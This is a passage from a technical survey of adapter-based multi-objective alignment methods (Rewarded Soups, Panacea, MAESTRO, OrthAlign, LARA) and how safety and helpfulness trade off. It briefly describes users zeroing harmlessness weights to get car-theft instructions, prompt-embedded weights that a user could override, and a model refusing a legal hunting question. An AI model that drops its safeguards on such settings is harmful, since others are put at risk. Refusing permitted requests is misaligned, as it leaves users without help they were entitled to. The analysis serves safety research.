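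Retention is an unreliable measure when the original improvement is small. In *Audit Before You Merge*, the mathematics adapter raised the MATH-500 score from 0.154 to 0.164. The merged model scored 0.170 at half strength and 0.142 at full strength, which gives retention of 160% and −120%, respectively. The standard error of each score was about 0.016, larger than the original improvement, so these percentages are not very informative.

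MergeProbe uses the first 10% of a new adapter's training to compare the adapter's updates and gradients with those of existing adapters, and to measure how much each adapter changes the model's activity on the other's inputs. A decision-tree model then predicts retention from these measurements. Depending on the prediction, MergeProbe merges the adapters, changes their weights, removes the conflicting parts or keeps some adapters separate.

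Tang and colleagues report results for mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and safety adapters. Directly averaging the updates retained 70.5% of the improvement on average but only 58.3% for safety, the lowest of the five. With OSRM, the average was 84.0% and the safety figure was 77.6%. With MergeProbe, they were 91.4% and 88.7%.

These figures come from a simulator and pilot runs, and Tang and colleagues say they illustrate the expected ordering. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much safety a real merge would preserve. The same caution applies to their example of a safety adapter and a mathematics adapter whose weights are nearly orthogonal but which still conflict when merged. If experiments on real models confirmed this example, it would be more direct evidence against relying on orthogonality than the image-generation study.

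MergeProbe also avoids much of the problem by keeping an average of 2.4 adapters separate. Merging them all directly reduced its average retention from 91.4% to 80.3%, below OSRM's 84.0%. Keeping a safety adapter separate preserves its full strength, but the system must then detect which requests need it. A harmful request disguised as a programming problem could go to the programming adapter instead.

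## One adapter per objective, mixed by preference weights

A merged model's balance between objectives is fixed before anyone uses it, but people want different balances. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, give the example of children, who need an extremely safe assistant, and chemists, who already know the hazards and mostly want help. Some researchers have therefore tried to let users choose the balance after training. A user could ask for 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, for example, and get a model to match. These percentages form a preference vector λ = (λ₁, …, λₘ), whose non-negative weights, one per objective, add up to 1.

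The obvious way to offer different balances between objectives is to train a separate model for each balance. Each objective has a reward model that scores responses, and reinforcement learning maximizes the weighted sum of the scores. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, this takes 11 training runs for two objectives and 66 for three.

### Rewarded Soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train only one model per reward, all from the same starting weights θ₀. If Δᵢ is the change that training on reward i produces, the model for a given preference is

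θ(λ) = θ₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + … + λₘΔₘ.

Two objectives need two training runs, whatever balance between them people later ask for. With LoRA, each Δᵢ is the update from one adapter, and the preferences are the weights on the adapters. Merging adds the weighted updates together, so there are no cross-terms between adapters.

Nothing guarantees that a model halfway between two good models is itself any good, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights. Rame and colleagues rely on a property called linear mode connectivity. For every reward Rₖ, it requires that

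Rₖ(θ(λ)) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₀ + Δ₁) + … + λₘRₖ(θ₀ + Δₘ).

In other words, the mixed model must score at least as well as the weighted average of the separately trained models. This tends to hold when the models share a pre-trained starting point and stay close to it during training, but it fails for networks trained from scratch. The researchers also propose a stronger hypothesis, that the mixed models lie on the Pareto frontier of the models that the same training could reach.

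### Mixing weights and mixing rewards

An invented example shows the difference between the two hypotheses. Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and starts at (0, 0). Its made-up rewards are

helpfulness = 10 − 4(x − 1)² − y²

harmlessness = 10 − x² − 4(y − 1)².

Training on helpfulness alone leads to (1, 0), and training on harmlessness alone leads to (0, 1).

| Model (invented rewards) | Weights | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
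|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | (0, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Trained on helpfulness | (1, 0) | 10 | 5 |
| Trained on harmlessness | (0, 1) | 5 | 10 |
| Weights mixed half and half | (0.5, 0.5) | 8.75 | 8.75 |
| Trained on the average reward | (0.8, 0.8) | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The two specialists' scores average 7.5 on each reward. The mixed model scores higher than that on both, so linear mode connectivity holds at this point. But the mixed model is not Pareto-optimal, because a model trained on the average of the two rewards scores higher still on both.

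The mixed model falls short because the preference weights must add to 1, which leaves each update at half strength. Adding both updates at full strength would give 9 on each reward, and adding both at 0.8 would reach the optimum, which no choice of λ can do. If the two rewards penalized errors in x and y equally, mixing weights and mixing rewards would give the same model. With less regular rewards, the midpoint could also be worse than either specialist.

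The real results were close to the favourable case. Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with LoRA to summarize text, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's frontier and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, mixing the weights from two training runs gave 0.367, while a separate run for each of many reward mixtures gave 0.340. On Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186.

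The experiments with a conversational assistant were an easier test of multi-objective alignment than they may seem. The reward models differed in architecture and training, but they all scored answers for adequacy. None of these experiments tested a conflict between helpfulness and refusal.

### Panacea

Rewarded Soups never trains on the intermediate balances that it later offers. Panacea trains one adapter on all of them. It writes the update to each matrix as

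W = W₀ + UΣVᵀ, with Σ = diag(σ₁, …, σₖ, sλ₁, …, sλₘ).

U and V are trained matrices whose columns are kept roughly at right angles to one another by a penalty. The first k entries of Σ are ordinary trained numbers. The last m hold the user's preferences, multiplied by a trained scale s that differs from matrix to matrix. Written as a sum, the update is

σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ + s(λ₁uₖ₊₁vₖ₊₁ᵀ + … + λₘuₖ₊ₘvₖ₊ₘᵀ).

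So at inference Panacea is also a weighted sum of adapters. A shared rank-8 adapter is always on, and each objective has a rank-1 adapter that its preference weight turns up or down. What differs from Rewarded Soups is the training loop:

1. Draw a random preference vector λ.
2. Insert it into every adapted matrix.
3. Compute the loss or reward for each objective and combine them using the same λ.
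4. Update U, V, the σs and s, then draw a new λ.

The adapters therefore learn to work together at many strengths. Zhong and colleagues prove that this recovers the whole Pareto frontier, provided that the adapter can represent the best model for every preference. They call the assumptions easy to satisfy, but this one takes for granted much of what the proof would need to establish, which is that an adapter with so few parameters can move a model to the best trade-off for every preference.

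The table compares the methods by hypervolume, the volume of score combinations that a method's frontier matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. Larger values are better, and values are comparable only within a row.

| Objectives, model and training | Rewarded Soups | Panacea |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless, Llama 1, reinforcement learning | 517 | 915 |
| Helpful and harmless, Llama 1, DPO | 0.319 | 0.322 |
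| Helpful and harmless, Llama 2, reinforcement learning | 519 | 840 |
| Helpful and harmless, Llama 2, DPO | 0.318 | 0.337 |
| Helpful, harmless and concise, Llama 2, reinforcement learning | 13,519 | 17,097 |
| Ten conversational qualities, Llama 3, SFT | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Panacea had the larger hypervolume in every comparison. Its advantage was large with reinforcement learning and small with DPO, where the score was how accurately the model ranked pairs of existing responses. The twelvefold gain with ten objectives could come from an average advantage of only about 28% in each, because volume multiplies across dimensions.

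On Llama 1, Panacea also beat models trained separately, one for each of the 11 balances tested. These models should have set an upper bound on its performance. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one objective helped with the other. The separate models may also have been less well trained.

In one ablation, adapting only attention, only the MLPs or only the first 10 layers worked about as well as adapting everything, while adapting only the last 10 layers did worse. This fits the small gains that Chen, Dong and Zhang found from preference tuning in the upper layers. Fixing s at a large or small value also gave a much worse frontier than training it, so the preference weights alone don't determine how strongly an objective acts on a matrix.

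### Which balances to train on

Panacea draws its preference vectors from a distribution chosen in advance. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, show that this choice matters. They trained Llama-2-7B with the preferences written into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"). Of the three fixed distributions they tried, the one concentrated around equal weights worked best when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

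MAESTRO changes the distribution of balances between objectives during training. Before each update, it samples some balances, scores the model's responses, and makes the balances on which the model does worst more likely to be sampled next. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO had a better trade-off frontier than Rewarded Soups and Panacea. It took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for Rewarded Soups and 20.37 for Panacea. Training a separate model for each of 11 balances took 101.94 GPU hours.

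On humour and helpfulness, MAESTRO only matched Bone Soups, a successor to Rewarded Soups that trains its specialists on skewed mixtures of the rewards. In this experiment, one specialist's reward was 70% one objective and 30% the other, and the second specialist's was the reverse. If the mixing weights undo this skew, a request for 60% of one objective gives the matching specialist a weight of 75%, since 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6. A request for 100% gives that specialist a weight of 175% and the other −75%, which extrapolates beyond both trained models.

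Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO beat Panacea at every balance, so on this pair Bone Soups must have beaten Panacea too. Evidently, training on intermediate balances is not always better than mixing specialists afterwards.

### OrthAlign and conflicting gradients

Two objectives conflict when their gradients point in opposing directions, so that a step that helps one harms the other. Mixing weights leaves any such conflict in place and lets the user choose a compromise. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OrthAlign*, try to remove the conflict while training on one objective after another.

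OrthAlign first trains a rank-16 adapter for harmlessness with DPO. It decomposes the resulting update into singular directions and collects k of the weakest output directions in a matrix Û. When it then trains for helpfulness, it replaces each gradient G with

ÛÛᵀG,

which keeps the new update out of the directions that the harmlessness update used most. To choose k, it temporarily strengthens the weak directions to the average level of the strong ones and checks how far the harmlessness reward falls. It uses the largest k that keeps the fall within a set tolerance. A larger k leaves more room to learn helpfulness but puts harmlessness at greater risk.

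The table shows results for a Llama-3 model with two sources of helpfulness data. The harmless rate is the share of AdvBench prompts the model answers safely, and the helpful score is a win rate judged by another language model. "Soups" here mixes DPO-trained models, and KnOTS is a merging method that first aligns the adapters' directions.

| Method | UltraFeedback: harmless | Helpful | HelpSteer2: harmless | Helpful |
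|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.5 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 59.2 |
| Soups | 56.3 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 67.3 |
| KnOTS | 85.5 | 59.7 | 83.2 | 62.7 |
| OrthAlign | 88.1 | 69.9 | 93.8 | 65.7 |

OrthAlign scored 32 points higher on safety than plain mixing with one dataset and 33 points higher with the other. It was also more helpful with UltraFeedback and slightly less helpful with HelpSteer2. But the comparison includes only one result per method for each dataset, so it doesn't show the full trade-off between safety and helpfulness. A mixture with more weight on harmlessness would presumably have been safer, though how helpful it would have been is unknown.

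Lin and colleagues also reversed the training order, and the method preserved the earlier objective much better when that objective was harmlessness. Harmlessness training alone gave a harmless rate of 90.4%, and adding helpfulness afterwards lowered it only to 88.1%. Helpfulness training alone gave a win rate of 77.2%, and adding harmlessness afterwards lowered it to 61.9%. Lin and colleagues concluded that order matters little, but they based this on the average of the two scores, which was similar for both orders (79.6 and 77.3).

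The adapters' placement may explain the difference. According to the training settings, the harmlessness adapters covered all the matrices, while the helpfulness adapters covered only attention. Helpfulness training, when it came second, therefore could not change the harmlessness update in the MLPs, with or without a projection. In the reverse order, harmlessness training could change the MLPs freely because they held no helpfulness update to avoid.

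The theory behind OrthAlign does not establish that the method preserves safety. It assumes that the gradient of the safety score lies entirely within the protected directions, which is close to assuming that the protection works. Also, as written, its main bound limits how much the safety score can rise, whereas the concern is how much it can fall.

OrthAlign also produces one fixed model, so a developer who wants a different trade-off has to change the tolerance or the number of directions and train again. In a test that used fixed numbers of directions, raising the number from 12 to 26 lowered the harmless rate from 93.8% to 81.3%. Helpfulness stayed between 63.6% and 65.8% from 14 directions upwards, so most of the added directions brought no clear benefit.

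### Routing each token

All the methods so far use the same mixing weights throughout a response, whereas *LARA* (Ekin, Choi and Jie, 2026) lets them change from token to token. Its modules resemble LoRA adapters, but they add a low-rank correction to the vector passed between layers rather than to a weight matrix. A small linear router uses that vector at one layer to divide a total weight of 1 among the modules.

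The researchers added seven behaviours to one frozen Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained six with supervised fine-tuning (two on code, and one each on general instructions, mathematics, medicine and summarization) and the seventh with DPO on general preferences. Together the modules took up 33 megabytes.

Routing worsened results only slightly when the subjects were distinct. Perplexity on mathematics was 1.38 with the mathematics module alone and 1.41 with the router, which assigned that module 96% of the weight across all seven. On the second code dataset, the router assigned the right module only 56% of the weight, and perplexity rose from 2.21 to 2.54. The DPO module ranked 64% of response pairs correctly with or without the router, compared with 55% for the original model.

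Fixed weights would dilute every module on every input, whereas a router can apply the mathematics module at nearly full strength on a mathematics problem and barely use it elsewhere. This suits objectives that apply to different inputs, but helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict on the same request, so both still have to be weighted. LARA's router sets those weights from the text, with no setting for the user's preference. Refusal was not among its seven behaviours, and Ekin and colleagues measured only how well the model predicted existing text, not whether the blended answers were better.

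### One answer from each adapter

The adapters can also be kept separate. Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026), in *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, train five rank-32 adapters together and take one answer from each. They aim to improve pass@5, which measures whether at least one of the five answers is correct. During training, only one correct answer in each group earns a reward, which is 1 − m/5 when m of the five are correct. An adapter therefore gains most from problems that the others fail.

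The group is compared with a single adapter that answers five times. Pass@1 is the accuracy of one answer, which for the group comes from a randomly picked adapter.

| Task | Single adapter: pass@1 | Pass@5 | Five adapters: pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sudoku puzzles | 40.9 | 74.2 | 34.6 | 80.3 |
| Knights and knaves (logic) | 56.8 | 90.6 | 39.8 | 93.2 |
| School mathematics | 52.1 | 85.5 | 56.6 | 90.4 |

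The group of five adapters did better on pass@5 in all three tasks, though its individual answers were worse on two of them. On sudoku, extra capacity doesn't explain the result, because a single adapter of rank 160 scored the same 74.2% as one of rank 32. The adapters had specialized, and 44% of the sudoku puzzles were solved by exactly one adapter, while only 6% were solved by all five. On every task, taking one answer from each adapter worked better than drawing five answers from randomly chosen adapters, which often leaves some out.

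For preferences, this approach would let a user compare a cautious answer with a more forthcoming one, each from a single, unmixed adapter. Mahajan and colleagues tested it only on problems with a correct answer, where a checker can choose between the responses. Generating several answers also increases the risk of harmful output. If each answer has a 2% chance of being harmful, five independent answers have a 9.6% chance of including at least one that is, and someone looking for harmful content needs only one.

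### How smoothly behaviour follows the weights

Average scores often do move smoothly. Rame and colleagues found that, in image captioning, both training rewards rose or fell steadily as the mixing weight λ changed, apart from noise. Setting λ equal to the user's stated preference was close to the best choice. *MATO* (2026) varied the balance between helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and found smooth, well-spread frontiers for three training-based methods. Prompting an ordinary model with the weights gave better scores overall, but the points were badly spread, so users had less control over the balance.

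Even when behavior changes steadily with an adapter's weight, the change may not be proportional. LARA has a strength setting γ that works like λ for a single adapter. Anyone can also rescale a LoRA update, although Ekin and colleagues write that weight-space methods lack such a control. Perplexity on code fell from 5.34 at γ = 0 to 2.01 at γ = 0.5 and 1.71 at γ = 1, so half the strength produced 92% of the improvement. Beyond 1 the control soon broke down, and perplexity rose to 7.31 at γ = 2 and 219 at γ = 3. A version with one module instead of six reached only 5.51 at γ = 3, so errors seem to build up across layers.

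Some preference weights also produce a model that is worse on both objectives than a model with different weights. Lee and colleagues found many such weights when they traded a summary's quality against its faithfulness to the source. The two reward models scored responses almost independently, so there was little trade-off to control.

Smooth averages can hide abrupt changes in individual answers. If 100 borderline requests each switch from an answer to a refusal at a different weight, the average harmlessness score rises gradually, even though no request gets an intermediate answer. In an example from Lee and colleagues, however, the middle setting did produce a sensible compromise. Asked which animals one can hunt for fun, MAESTRO listed some when all the weight was on helpfulness. At an even balance, it also advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness,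 it refused to answer, even though the question was about a legal activity.

### One weight for every prompt

A single preference vector applies to every prompt, so it has the same limitation as a single λ. If a chemist sets helpfulness to 90% to get frank answers about reagents, the same setting applies to questions about poisoning someone.

*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) therefore trains a small adapter that infers suitable weights from each prompt. It also argues that users often don't know what balance to ask for, such as when they want advice on a sensitive political topic. The paper proves that weights chosen per prompt can outperform fixed ones, which is expected because a per-prompt rule can also assign the same weights to every prompt. Inferring the right weights is harder.

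A weighted sum is also a poor way to express a limit. With equal weights, a model that gains three points in helpfulness and loses two in harmlessness gets a higher total score, however unsafe it already was. A developer might want a model to be as helpful as possible while answering no more than 1% of dangerous requests, but no fixed pair of weights guarantees that limit. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that linear combinations of rewards cannot represent every kind of preference.

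The weights have no natural units, so the effect of a user's 50% setting depends on how the developer scaled the rewards. If the developer multiplies the harmlessness reward by ten and trains on the weighted sum, the same setting produces a much more cautious model than before.

### Who sets the weights

If users have full control over the preference weights, they can turn harmlessness off. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asks Panacea how to steal a car. The model declines when all the weight is on harmlessness and gives instructions when all the weight is on helpfulness. They present this as adapting to different needs, but someone who intends to steal a car could choose the same setting.

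An operator can keep some control by restricting which weights users can choose, for example by requiring at least 60% on harmlessness. With Rewarded Soups or Panacea, the weights enter through the model's parameters, so nothing typed into a prompt would change that limit. MAESTRO's weights are ordinary text at the start of the prompt, which a user might try to imitate or override. With any of these methods, a minimum weight on harmlessness does not guarantee a minimum level of safety, so the operator would still have to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal across the whole permitted range.
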